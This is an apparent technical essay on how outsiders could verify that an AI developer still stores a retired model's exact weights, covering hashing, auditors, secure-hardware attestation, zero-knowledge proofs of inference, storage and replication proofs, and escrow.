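If a developer hashes the file together with a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret, outsiders can't test a guess or a stolen copy against the published hash. The developer is still bound to the original file, since finding another file and salt with the same hash would require a collision. When it wants someone to check the model, it gives them the salt along with the file. In a Merkle tree, each block that someone might guess needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one would let that person test guesses about the others.

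For the weights alone, a salt adds little secrecy and makes copies harder to check. A historian who found an old copy could check it against an ordinary hash without anyone's help, but could check it against a salted one only if the developer had preserved the salt and was willing to share it. The simplest arrangement is to use an ordinary hash for the weights and a salted one for any small files the developer wants to keep secret. The salts then belong in the model bundle, because if the developer loses them, nobody can check those files, even if the files are intact.

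## Tying the hash to the model that people used

A developer could publish the hash of a five-terabyte file of zeros under the name of a famous model and store the file for thirty years. The file would pass every storage test, even if the developer had deleted the real model on the first day.

A storage test only checks whether a file matches a published hash, and here it does. More frequent or mathematically stronger tests wouldn't help, because the developer is storing the file it registered.

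Anyone who saw a few blocks of a file of zeros would notice the problem, so a more careful cheat would register random numbers or the weights of some cheaper model. Both kinds of cheating are less likely than an engineer registering the wrong snapshot by mistake.

Outsiders therefore need separate evidence that the registered file is the model that answered people's questions. An auditor could inspect the servers, secure hardware could sign a record of what it loaded, or the developer could prove mathematically that the registered weights produce the model's answers.

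### An auditor at deployment

While a model is in service, an auditor can randomly pick a few of the servers that handle customer requests and hash the weights files they load, without the weights ever leaving the company. If the result matches the published hash, the auditor signs a statement saying so.

The auditor should bring their own hashing program, since one supplied by the developer could simply print the expected value. They should hash the files on disk and then watch the servers load them, because the weights no longer match the file's hash once a server has split them across many chips and possibly converted them to another format.

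The auditor also has to confirm that customers' requests reach these servers, for example by sending an unusual prompt from an ordinary account and checking that it arrives. Without this check, a company could have an auditor correctly certify one model and then put another into production, as *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes.

The public still has to trust the auditor's honesty and skill, and assume the developer didn't switch files between visits. But a developer that is still running the real model has little reason to build a second system just to fool the auditor.

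After a model is retired, an auditor can no longer follow customers' requests to the weights that answer them. The auditor can hash the archived file, but has only the developer's word and logs as evidence of which model it is. Running the file and comparing its answers with the retired model's old answers would help, though similar answers don't establish that the archived file is identical to the one customers used.

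### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and can sign a statement about what is running there. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment and the signed statement an attestation. *PAL*M* (2026), a paper on attesting the properties of large generative models, explains that a report from Intel's version covers the software in the protected area and any data which that software adds while running. The added data can include a hash of the weights. The chain from the chip to the published hash then has five steps:

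1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the public key that goes with it.
2. When the protected area starts up, the chip hashes the software loaded into it.
3. That software hashes the weights and adds the result to the report, together with a random number that the verifier has just chosen. The random number stops the developer from reusing an old report.
4. The chip signs the report.
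5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the software's hash against that of a program someone has inspected, and the weights' hash against the published one.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design of this kind, which hashes the weights once at startup and signs the inputs and outputs of each run. A user who kept a signed response would have evidence about the model that answered them. Without the signed outputs, the attestation would show only that some machine had loaded the right file.

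Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), which need the same protection. For NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the verifier checks one report from the main processor and another from the GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the GPU's report for the earlier Hopper generation as confirming that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU running in confidential mode. To learn which weights are on the GPU, the verifier still has to rely on the software that loaded them.

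If that software hashes one file and loads another, the chip will still sign the report. Someone has to read the software's code to rule this out, probably an auditor, because developers keep their inference code secret.

Attestation also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that it moves the trust to the manufacturer's master keys, built-in software and defences against side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the verifier's list of approved software has to be up to date. Anyone who extracted the signing key from a single chip could attest to any hash they liked. A developer that owns its servers can take one apart without time pressure, so it is better placed than most attackers to try to extract a key.

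*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that attestation slows a model with 8 billion weights by less than 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. But Song notes that attestation depends on particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a developer that serves one model on several kinds of chip could attest to only part of its service.

Secure hardware could also record where the weights came from. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, and Millet, of Mithril Security, demonstrated this in July 2024 with a security chip found in most servers. Their system signs a certificate that binds the training code and data to the resulting weights. This would rule out a file of zeros, but it wouldn't show that the company later served those weights. The demonstration ran on Microsoft's cloud and covered only fine-tuning, and no third party had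 audited it.

### Proving that the registered weights gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here the developer publishes a commitment C, a value that binds it to one set of weights, and later proves a statement of this form:

There are weights W such that Commit(W) = C and Model(W, x) = y.

The verifier sees the commitment C, the prompt x and the answer y, but never the weights.

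*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a general system for such proofs. The developer converts its model into a circuit, a long list of simple arithmetic steps, and generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. It then publishes the model's answers to a set of test questions, each with a proof that includes a hash of the weights. Later, a user who has kept a prompt and the reply can challenge the developer to prove that weights with the same hash produce that reply.

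This challenge addresses the file-of-zeros objection. A model made of zeros responds to every prompt in the same way, so the developer could not prove that it had produced a user's saved reply. A different working model would almost certainly fail too, unless the developer had trained it to reproduce that reply. Making the proof requires the weights, so a successful proof also shows that somebody still had them that day, or at least the parts of the model that the prompt used.

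In 2024 the method was far too slow for real chatbots. The largest language model South and colleagues tried had 250,000 weights, and one proof took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key. A model that writes text needs one such proof for every token (a word or part of a word).

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, save time by checking only a small random part of the calculation. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron j computes a value, its activation, from the activations of the neurons that feed into it:

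a_j = φ(Σ w_ij × a_i)

where w_ij is the weight on the connection from neuron i to neuron j, and φ is a fixed function. The protocol works like this:

1. The developer publishes a Merkle root of the weights in advance.
2. When a question comes in, the server sends its answer with a second Merkle root, which commits it to every activation in the calculation.
3. The verifier picks a random path from one output neuron back to the input, passing through one neuron in each layer.
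4. For each neuron on the path, the server reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights on those connections, with Merkle proofs for all of them.
5. The verifier recomputes each activation on the path and rejects the answer if any of them is wrong.

The verifier follows a path because two models often differ visibly only in their later layers, and checking a single random neuron could miss the difference. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the method reliably told models apart. Three strategies for forging the activations failed across millions of paths. Making a proof takes milliseconds, while an earlier system, zkLLM, takes about 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion weights.

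Checking random paths is fast, but it can miss small changes. If someone alters a single neuron in a layer of 10,000, one random path has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, and an even chance of catching it takes about 7,000 paths. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against every possible form of cheating on a language model as an open problem. The protocol also reveals some of the weights each time it runs, so the developer of a closed model could use it only with an auditor it trusted.

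It also assumes that somebody computed the commitment to the weights correctly at the end of training, which is what is in doubt here. A developer that had committed to the wrong model could pass by running that model whenever a verifier asked a question. South and colleagues' challenge avoids this only when the user picks a reply received in ordinary use, before anyone was testing.

The verifier also has to check what a proof refers to. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) took a generic proof of inference and swapped the details attached to it in six ways. The proof remained valid every time because nothing in it depended on those details. In their own system, the verifier accepts a proof only for a specific request, weights commitment and numerical settings. They tested the system on reward models (models that score other models' answers) with 1 to 8 billion weights, and each complete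 proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce.

### The largest models proved so far

By late 2026, researchers could prove the answers of models as large as those that companies sell. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve system handles a larger open model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. It has 400.7 billion weights, about 1.6 million times as many as South and colleagues' largest language model, though it uses only about 16 billion weights for each token. FlashProve hides the weights, and by default each proof covers one token, the model's top choice after a passage of 1,024 tokens.

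| System | Largest language model | Time for a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 weights | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | About 15 minutes | Yes |
| Liao and colleagues | 8 billion | At most 206 seconds for one score | From the public, though auditors see some data |
| Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
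| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per passage, in batches of 24 | Yes |

These proofs are still slow for everyday use. Solberg's take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But an outsider checking on a retired model might want only one proof a month, and Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for Solberg's system. Each proof reveals a little of the encoded weights, and a client could reconstruct them all after about 19,000 proofs. Monthly proofs for thirty years would total only 360, but a company may not accept any leak. FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, which is more than enough.

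These systems don't prove the calculation that ordinary servers run, which is the harder problem for preservation. Servers use floating-point arithmetic, where rounding depends on the hardware and on which requests the server handles together. The proofs need exact whole numbers, so Solberg and Anthropic convert each model to an integer version, which behaves slightly differently. On a standard test text, Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version of its model differs from the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

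An honest developer could therefore fail a challenge based on a saved reply. At 86.3% agreement, a 100-token reply would contain about 14 tokens that the integer version would not have chosen. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard, which suits old conversations better. But a looser standard would also make it easier for a closely related model to pass.

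The conversion also affects what the developer has to keep. The commitment covers the integer weights, and Solberg states that the proof does not use the original file. A developer that had lost the original and kept only the converted copy could therefore go on producing valid proofs indefinitely. Anyone can repeat the conversion of an open model and check the commitment, but for a closed model an auditor would have to watch the conversion once and hash the files before and after. Solberg insists that the verifier must never get the commitment from the company running the model.

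Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid the conversion with FlashProve-Next. It commits to the weights as the company deploys them and checks random parts of the floating-point calculation, allowing for rounding. It has so far proved answers from much smaller models, taking 450 seconds for one with 0.6 billion weights. By default, it accepts a response even if operations making up just under half of the computing work are wrong. This threshold is loose, but the check would still catch a company that answered with an entirely different model.

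### Putting the hash in the model's name

A 2026 proposal is to include an identity hash in each model ID, the exact name a developer's software uses to request a particular snapshot. Customers' records would then pair each answer with a hash, and thousands of people would hold copies that the company couldn't change later. A new snapshot or a version rounded to fewer bits would get a new ID, so the company couldn't swap one in under the old name without making a false statement to every customer.

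A server can attach any hash to any answer, so the ID alone doesn't prove which model produced it. Under the proposal, developers would therefore also make answers replayable, so that the same weights, prompt and settings always produce the same text. Someone with access to the weights, such as an auditor or an outside custodian holding a deposited copy, could then rerun a customer's old prompt and compare the result word for word. Another suggestion is to run a new model's safety tests inside secure hardware and keep the full transcripts, which would tie the published results to the same hash.

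Most services don't produce replayable answers today. Solberg points out that a single changed token alters everything after it, so a tiny rounding difference can lead to a different reply. Solberg's integer version of a model avoids this by producing identical results every time. It runs as fast as a common 8-bit version of the same model when serving one request at a time, and generates text at 79% of that version's speed when serving 32 at once. To replay an answer years later, the developer would need the model bundle, the settings used for that answer, and the random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices).

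A developer that can't offer exact replay could save small fingerprints of the model's internal activations as it answers. The method in *TOPLOC* needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token reply. In the paper's tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms, even when the check ran on different hardware. The person checking still needs the weights, but the developer could put the fingerprints in a public archive the day the model answers.

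### Models retired without a hash

If a model was retired before anyone published its hash, it is too late to establish some of these links. An auditor can't inspect servers that no longer run the model. Secure hardware can attest that it loaded a certain file today, but not that another machine loaded the same file in 2024. Nobody can recover activation fingerprints that the developer never recorded.

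The developer's old deployment logs may provide weaker evidence. Engineers often compute hashes when they copy large files between systems, so these logs may contain hashes from when the model was in service. The developer controls the logs, but it had no reason to falsify them at the time. A matching record held by a cloud company would be harder to dismiss.

The public also has evidence in saved conversations. The best are requests sent through a developer's API with the full prompt and settings recorded, because a chatbot adds instructions that users never see. An auditor could run the archived model on these prompts, or the developer could prove that the archived weights fit the replies. Conversations that nobody had posted online would be more convincing, since an outsider could be surer that the developer hadn't trained a substitute on them, although the developer might have kept its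 own copies. A very good match could show that the archived file is the right model or something very close to it, but it couldn't rule out a few damaged bits or slight rounding of the weights.

Some retired models are still running. Paying subscribers can still use Claude Opus 3, for example, so an auditor could follow a request to the servers and hash the files there. That would link the hash to the model that subscribers use now, but the auditor would need Anthropic's records to connect that model to the one released in 2024. An auditor could do the same for any retired Claude model that Amazon or Google still offers.

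OpenAI still offers two versions of GPT-4o to developers and will shut them down on 14 January 2027. Until then, an auditor could hash their weights on the servers that run them for customers, and those customers could save prompts and replies for later checks.

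## Proving that the file is still stored

A developer that has deleted a model can keep publishing its hash, but it can't answer new questions about the file's contents. Storage proofs rely on this. The verifier sends an unpredictable question, called a challenge, and the prover (the party that claims to hold the file) has to work out the answer from the file.

Cryptographers designed most of these proofs for cloud storage customers, who prepare a file themselves and hand it to a company they don't fully trust. An AI developer that stores its own models both prepares the file and answers the challenges. Several well-known schemes fail in that situation, because whoever prepared the file can answer the challenges without keeping the file.

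### A hash with a secret key

The simplest storage proof uses a keyed hash, which a program computes from the file together with a random number called the key. Juels and Kaliski, in *PORs*, the 2007 paper that introduced proofs of retrievability, describe how it works:

1. While the verifier has the file, it picks a random key, computes the keyed hash and keeps both secret.
2. Some time later, it sends the key to the prover.
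3. The prover computes the keyed hash of its own copy and returns the result, which the verifier compares with the one it saved.

The prover can't work out the answer before it learns the key, and afterwards it needs every bit of the file. The program must process the key before the file, though, because SHA-256 works through its input from start to finish. If the key came last, a prover could process the file once, save the 32-byte intermediate result, delete the file and still answer every challenge.

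Juels and Kaliski looked for something better than keyed hashes because the verifier needs a separate key and hash for every future test, and the prover has to read the whole file each time. Those reads would burden an archive that holds many customers' files and expects to read each one only occasionally.

Testing a retired model this way takes little storage or computing time. Monthly tests of a two-terabyte model for thirty years require 360 keys and hashes, which take up about 23 kilobytes. For each test, the developer would spend 33 minutes reading the file at one gigabyte per second. Preparing all the answers means hashing 720 terabytes, which would take 100 hours on a processor core that hashes two gigabytes per second, and many cores could share the work. Each test covers every bit of the file and reveals nothing useful about the weights.

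The drawback is that someone other than the developer has to compute the hashes from the real file and keep the keys secret. If the developer learned the keys early, it could compute all 360 answers and then delete the model. The tests would also end if the auditor lost the keys.

### Checking a random sample

In later schemes, the prover doesn't have to read the whole file. In Juels and Kaliski's main scheme, the verifier encrypts the file and hides random check blocks, called sentinels, among the encrypted blocks. To test the prover, the verifier asks for the blocks at some of the sentinels' positions. The prover can't tell sentinels from data, so if it deletes a fifth of the file, it will lose about a fifth of the sentinels too. Sentinels typically make up about 2% of the stored file. The sentinels and the redundant data for repairing small losses make the stored file about 15% larger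 than the original.

Juels and Kaliski give the example of a two-gigabyte file with a million sentinels, where the verifier requests 1,000 sentinels in each test. If 0.5% of the stored blocks are corrupt, one test has at least a 71% chance of detecting it, and the chance that twelve tests all miss it is less than one in a million. But requesting a sentinel reveals it, so each can be used only once, and a million sentinels last for 1,000 tests, or about three years of daily testing.

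*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) introduced the proof of data possession, which can be repeated any number of times. The file's owner uses a secret key to compute a tag for each block, and the server stores the tags with the blocks. When the verifier picks some blocks at random, the server combines them into one short number and their tags into another, and the verifier checks that the two numbers are consistent. A longer version of the paper, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the example of a four-gigabyte file, for which the challenge is 168 bytes long, the answer is 148 bytes, and the tags take up 128 megabytes, about 3% of the size of the file.

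A random sample works because large losses are hard to miss. If a fraction f of the blocks is missing and the verifier checks c random blocks, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)^c

The size of the file doesn't appear in this formula. Ateniese and colleagues use 460 samples, which detect a 1% loss 99% of the time. A two-terabyte model divided into blocks of 4,096 bytes has about 488 million blocks, and 460 samples would give these results:

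| Missing part of the file | Chance that one audit detects it |
|---|---|
| One block | About 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 5% | All but certain (it fails about once in 18 billion audits) |

Sampling is very likely to reveal that a developer has deleted a model, but it rarely catches minor damage. With one audit a month, an auditor would need nearly 90,000 years on average to find a single missing block.

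### Repairing small losses

At 16 bits per weight, one missing block would contain only 2,048 of the model's trillion weights, but the file would no longer match its hash. Damage to the tokenizer could be far worse. A ten-megabyte tokenizer is such a small part of the bundle that an audit of 460 random samples would include any of it only about one time in 430, so it makes sense to check the small files in full every time.

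The usual remedy is to store the weights with an erasure code, which adds redundant blocks so that the developer can rebuild missing ones. In the simplest example, a third block records where the bits of two data blocks differ, so any one of the three can be rebuilt from the other two. Larger codes apply the same idea to many blocks.

If a developer uses an ideal code to make the file 5% larger, any set of blocks as large as the original file is enough to rebuild all of it. The model then cannot be recovered only if more than 4.8% of the enlarged file is missing. An audit of 460 blocks would miss a loss that large about once in 5.6 billion times. The developer can repair any smaller loss if it notices the damage before more accumulates.

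Encoding a huge file as a single unit is slow, so practical schemes divide it into chunks. In Juels and Kaliski's example, each chunk of 223 blocks gets 32 redundant ones, and a chunk that loses 33 blocks can't be repaired. Someone who knew which blocks belonged together could delete just 33 from one chunk, and for a two-terabyte model each audit would have only about a 1 in 37,000 chance of detecting the loss. *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) prevents this by secretly shuffling and encrypting the redundant blocks, so that the server can't tell which chunk they belong to.

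A developer that encoded its own file would know the grouping, so shuffling wouldn't hide it. But this weakness matters less for a model than for a company's accounts, because deleting 33 blocks would destroy about 68,000 of a trillion weights, and a developer that wanted to ruin the model would have to delete much more.

### Getting the whole file back from the answers

A proof of data possession shows that the prover holds most or all of the file. A proof of retrievability is stronger, because it shows that someone could recover the whole file from what the prover holds. Cryptographers define retrievability using an extractor, a procedure that sends the prover many challenges and reconstructs the file from the answers alone. A scheme counts as a proof of retrievability if the extractor succeeds with any prover that passes the ordinary test often enough, whatever software that prover runs.

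The extractor can recover the blocks even when each answer is only a sum. Suppose two blocks contain the numbers 5 and 7. The extractor first requests their sum and gets 12. It then requests the first plus twice the second and gets 19. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives the second block, 7, so the first block is 5. With more blocks, the extractor needs more challenges but uses the same method. The erasure code fills in any blocks that the prover has lost.

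Shacham and Waters, in *Compact Proofs of Retrievability* (2008), gave the first schemes with a full proof that extraction works against any cheating prover. They criticized the 2007 work on data possession for not proving this, and argued that a guarantee covering only 90% of the data isn't good enough for most uses. Their simpler scheme works as follows, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime:

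1. The owner chooses a secret number α and a secret function F. The tag for block number i, whose content is b_i, is t_i = F(i) + α × b_i.
2. The verifier picks some blocks at random, with a random multiplier r_i for each.
3. The prover returns two sums, B = Σ r_i × b_i and T = Σ r_i × t_i.
4. The verifier accepts if T = α × B + Σ r_i × F(i).

In a second version, the owner makes the tags with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check an answer. Each challenge is 20 bytes and each answer 40 bytes, at a security level typical for the time.

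These guarantees assume that the extractor can return the prover to an earlier state and query it again. Juels and Kaliski compare this to having a copy of the server's memory or a backup tape. Without this kind of assumption, a prover could answer every test and then refuse to respond when someone tries to retrieve the whole file. A successful proof therefore means that the file is recoverable from the prover's machines, but it can't force the prover to hand the file over. This gap hardly matters for Anthropic's promise, because the company promised only to keep the weights, not to release them.

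### When the prover prepared the file

Sentinels and tags both depend on a secret that the prover doesn't know, but a developer that set up the scheme for its own model would know the secret. Juels and Kaliski's verifier generates all the sentinels from a short key, so a developer with that key could delete the file and regenerate any sentinel on request.

Cheating with tags is just as easy. A developer that knows α and F can delete the model and still pass Shacham and Waters's test for decades by setting B to zero and computing T = Σ r_i × F(i). Letting the public check the answers doesn't prevent this, because the developer still has the private key that makes the tags.

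To avoid this, an auditor can make the tags during a single visit and then destroy the private key. This works only if the developer never obtains the key. The public version also assumes that nobody can work out the private key from the public one, which is risky over thirty years because a large quantum computer could do it.

A Merkle tree avoids the problem because it involves no secret. To answer a challenge, the developer has to reveal the chosen blocks, and it can't reconstruct a deleted block from the tree, even though it built the tree. Fisch, Bonneau and colleagues, in *Scaling Proof-of-Replication for Filecoin Mining*, treat this as a "keyless" proof. They warn that when a proof uses a secret key, whoever prepares the data may be colluding with the prover.

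Merkle audits are also fast. In *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts*, Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues (2026) stored up to 10,000 files and recorded the root on a test blockchain. Their audits found all 2,205 files modified in one set of experiments and all 830 deleted in another, with no false alarms. Checking one file took about 10 milliseconds. But they suspect only the storage company and trust the data's owner to register the right root. An AI developer that stores its own models fills both roles, so someone independent has to confirm at registration that the root was computed from the real model and not from a file of zeros.

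The same person should check the erasure code. A Merkle tree proves that each block is the one the developer committed to, but not that the redundant blocks are correct. If a software bug filled them with meaningless data, every audit would still pass, and the developer might discover the mistake only when it tried to repair a failed disk.

Blockchain designers face the same difficulty, because whoever publishes a batch of data also encodes it and may be dishonest. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Encodable Locally Testable Codes for Collective Data Availability Sampling*, discuss three remedies:

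- **Fraud proofs:** somebody who has the data finds a wrongly encoded part and publishes the evidence.
- **Erasure code commitments:** the published value itself guarantees that all the blocks the publisher reveals fit one correct encoding.
- **Local tests:** each verifier requests a small group of related symbols and checks that they satisfy the code's equations.

Zhang and colleagues develop local tests that need only one Merkle root. They prove that if enough verifiers pool their samples, it is extremely unlikely that all the tests succeed and the data still can't be recovered. But the pooled samples amount to a copy of the data, which is acceptable for a public blockchain but not for a model whose weights are secret. Fraud proofs don't suit a secret model either, because nobody outside the company has the data to check for errors. It is simpler to have an auditor run the encoding program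 again on the verified original and compare the resulting root with the published one.

### Choosing the blocks in public

If the developer knew which 460 blocks the next audit would request, it could keep those and delete the rest. The verifier could pick the blocks at random, but the public would have to trust that the verifier hadn't shared its choice in advance. Letting the developer generate the random numbers would be worse, because it could keep generating new ones until the challenge avoided all the missing blocks. With 1% of the file missing, this would take about 100 attempts. Even with 5% missing, it would take about 18 billion, which a modern graphics chip could probably manage within minutes.

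A randomness beacon solves this by publishing a new random number at regular intervals. One example is drand, run by a group called the League of Entropy. Its members sign each round jointly, and nobody can compute the random number until enough of them have taken part. A few dishonest members can't predict or change it, but a large enough group could secretly predict every future number. According to FilOz's *Proof of Data Possession (PDP)*, the documentation for a storage system that takes its challenges from drand, this decentralization prevents any single party from controlling which blocks are checked.

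An audit doesn't need an auditor if a beacon is used to choose the blocks. On the first of each month, for example, a published rule could turn the beacon's latest number into 460 block positions, and the developer would have an hour to post those blocks in a public log. Because nobody could have known the number earlier, the proof must be new, and the log's timestamp shows that it arrived before the deadline. Anyone could check the proof, even years later.

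### Keeping the weights secret

Each block of a two-terabyte file needs 29 hashes to connect it to the Merkle root, so an audit of 460 blocks sends about 2.3 megabytes, of which 1.9 megabytes are raw weights. Proofs that use an ordinary Merkle tree therefore reveal part of the file, although the LessWrong post that proposed "proof of retention" says that such proofs reveal nothing about the file's contents. Over thirty years, monthly audits would publish about 340 million of the model's trillion weights, and daily audits would publish 1% of them.

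The easiest way to reduce the leak is to use smaller blocks, because the chance of detecting a given percentage loss depends on the number of samples, not their size. With 32-byte blocks, an audit would reveal only 7,360 weights, and thirty years of monthly audits would reveal fewer than three million. The full Merkle tree would be larger than the model, but the developer could store just the upper levels and recompute the rest from the file when needed. A developer might consider this leak harmless, but could no longer claim that the proofs reveal nothing.

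If the developer encrypts the file before building the tree, the revealed blocks look random and disclose nothing about the weights, but an audit would then succeed even if the developer had lost the key. Juels and Kaliski mention a scheme by Shah and colleagues that also requires the storage company to prove that it still has the decryption key. A developer could also register an encrypted file of zeros, which looks the same as an encrypted model and can be regenerated from the key alone. To rule this out, an auditor would have to decrypt the file at registration.

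In schemes that use tags, masking can hide the data from the verifier. Without it, a verifier that collects enough answers made of sums can solve for the blocks. According to Tadi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues solved this by masking the server's response. In effect, the server adds a fresh random number to the sum in a way that still lets the verifier check the answer. But masking doesn't stop a developer that made its own tags from forging answers, so the tags would again have to come from an outsider.

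A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove that it knows blocks and hashes that lead from the challenged positions to the Merkle tree's published root, without revealing any of them. For 460 blocks of 4,096 bytes, the proof would have to cover about 57,000 repetitions of the mixing step inside SHA-256. General-purpose proving software can handle that much computation, but nobody seems to have packaged such software for retired models.

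### Storage proofs in use

The proof-of-retention proposal describes the necessary tools as off the shelf. This is true of Merkle trees, public logs and randomness beacons, which Filecoin already combines in a working storage service. Filecoin is a network of independent companies that rent out storage and must prove that they still hold their customers' files. According to Filecoin's *About PDP*, the storage provider builds a Merkle tree over the data, and a program on a blockchain uses the randomness beacon drand to generate random challenges. The provider responds with Merkle proofs, which the program checks.

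The Filecoin network launched its Proof of Data Possession service in the spring of 2025. *Introducing Proof of Data Possession (PDP)* describes a demonstration in which a provider stored DeepSeek R1, an open model with about 670 billion weights, and proved that it had the model. So storage proofs for a large language model already exist, in the easy case where the weights are public and a customer gives them to someone else to store.

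Filecoin (2026) reported that customers had stored about 49 tebibytes in 478 active datasets by March 2026. The system checks each dataset every 24 hours and stops paying providers that no longer submit proofs. By default, it places copies with two independent providers. A public website shows each provider's record of successes and failures, which is close to what the proof-of-retention proposal recommends for retired models.

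A developer could use much of the same software to prove storage on its own servers. It would need to add a way to hide the weights and an independent check of the root and the erasure code. None of this requires new mathematics, but it is harder than using off-the-shelf software as is.

The proposal's cost estimate, about $10,000 over thirty years, is better supported. Filecoin's introductory price is $2.50 per binary terabyte per month for each copy. At that price, storing two copies of a five-terabyte model for thirty years would cost about $8,200. According to Filecoin, another service on the network, Storacha, charges $5.99 per terabyte per month, or about $10,800 for the same model over thirty years.

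These prices come from young companies that store ordinary files, and no developer would put the unencrypted weights of a closed model on their servers. The estimate also leaves out staff, security, moving the files to new hardware and paying auditors, any of which could easily cost more than the storage. But even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be about $1 million over thirty years, or 1% of a $100 million training cost. Computing the proofs adds little, since a sampled audit reads only a few megabytes.

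### The time between audits

Ateniese, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Proof of Storage-Time* that ordinary storage proofs guarantee that data is available at the time of each challenge, but not between challenges. A storage company could take a customer's data offline and bring it back only for the next challenge.

One method makes the prover run a long chain of tests by itself. Each challenge depends on the previous answer and on a delay function, a calculation that takes a set amount of time even on many processors. The prover therefore can't run through a month's tests in an hour and then put the file away, and the verifier only has to check the result at the end. Preparing a 64-megabyte file for a month of hourly tests took less than four minutes. The method depends on estimating how fast the best available hardware can run the delay function, because a prover with a faster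 machine could finish early.

Gaps between audits matter much less for a retired model than for hospital records, which must be available at any hour. Nobody can recreate lost weights, so if a developer passes an audit in 2030, the file must have existed somewhere ever since it was registered, even if nobody tested it for years. The developer could still delete it the day after the audit, and outsiders wouldn't know until the next one.

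More frequent audits would reveal a loss sooner and make it easier to establish when it happened and who was responsible, but the model could be recovered only if another copy existed.

### One copy is enough to pass

A developer can pass every audit described so far with only one copy on one disk. Asking for two proofs doesn't help, since the developer can produce both from the same copy.

A proof of replication is meant to show that the prover stores a stated number of separate copies. In the basic version that Fisch and colleagues describe, the prover transforms each copy using a different identification number. The transformation is deliberately slow but fast to reverse. The verifier then asks for random blocks of each transformed copy within a time limit. A prover that had kept only one copy would have to run the slow transformation to produce any missing copy, and would answer too late.

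The slowness is a burden for large files. Fisch and colleagues calculate that the basic version would need more than 13 days to prepare one gigabyte on a machine that can do little in parallel. They therefore link the blocks so that each depends on many earlier ones. Filecoin's *Stacked DRG PoRep* describes the version that the network adopted, in which preparing a copy is still slow and can't be sped up by using more processors.

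Even a perfect result would not show that the copies are independent. Fisch and colleagues note that the copies could all be on the same hard drive. They also explain that a prover could encrypt all its copies together under one key, store the key beside them and quickly decrypt everything for each test. If that key were damaged, every copy would become unreadable. The prover would save no space by doing this, so the proof still works against someone who cheats to save money. But an AI developer has little reason to economize on storage, and the main threat to its copies is an accident.

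Response times can provide some evidence that copies are in different places. Fisch and colleagues mention that a verifier could combine storage proofs with a limit on how far away the server can be. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a server that answers within five milliseconds can't be more than 750 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. If verifiers near two data centres 3,000 kilometres apart both get answers that fast, one copy can't be serving both. The method requires fast storage, because an ordinary hard drive can take longer than five milliseconds to find a block, and a tape archive takes far longer. Running this test would have revealed that a South Korean data centre kept many of its backups in the same room as the originals.

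Bowers, Juels and Oprea (2009) argue in *HAIL* that testing a single server has limited value, because discovering that a file is corrupt doesn't help if there is nowhere else to get it. Their system spreads the file across several servers, with redundant blocks on some of them. A trusted verifier tests the servers regularly, and when one fails, it uses the others to rebuild the missing part. With five servers, three could hold parts of the model and two could hold redundant blocks, so that any three would be enough to rebuild everything. A two-terabyte model would then take about 3.3 terabytes plus some redundancy within each server, compared with 10 terabytes for five full copies.

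A file stored with HAIL can survive even if every server fails at some point, as long as only a limited number fail between one round of tests and the next. A developer could use it across its own data centres to protect a model from fires and broken disks. But a mistake by administrators who manage all the servers, or a decision by management, could still erase every part of the file at once. Some of the servers would have to belong to somebody else to rule that out.

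## Depositing weights with an outside custodian

A developer can protect a retired model from the developer's own later decisions by putting a copy of its weights in escrow. An independent custodian holds the copy and may release it only under agreed conditions.

Most escrow agreements today concern software. The depositor is a software company, and the deposit is its source code, the human-readable text from which programmers build a program. The beneficiary is a customer that relies on the program and receives the code if the company can no longer maintain the program. According to Out-Law News, the events that trigger release usually include the company's bankruptcy, a failure to support the customer, and a change in the software's ownership. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reports that 62% of surveyed companies always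 or sometimes included escrow in their software agreements.

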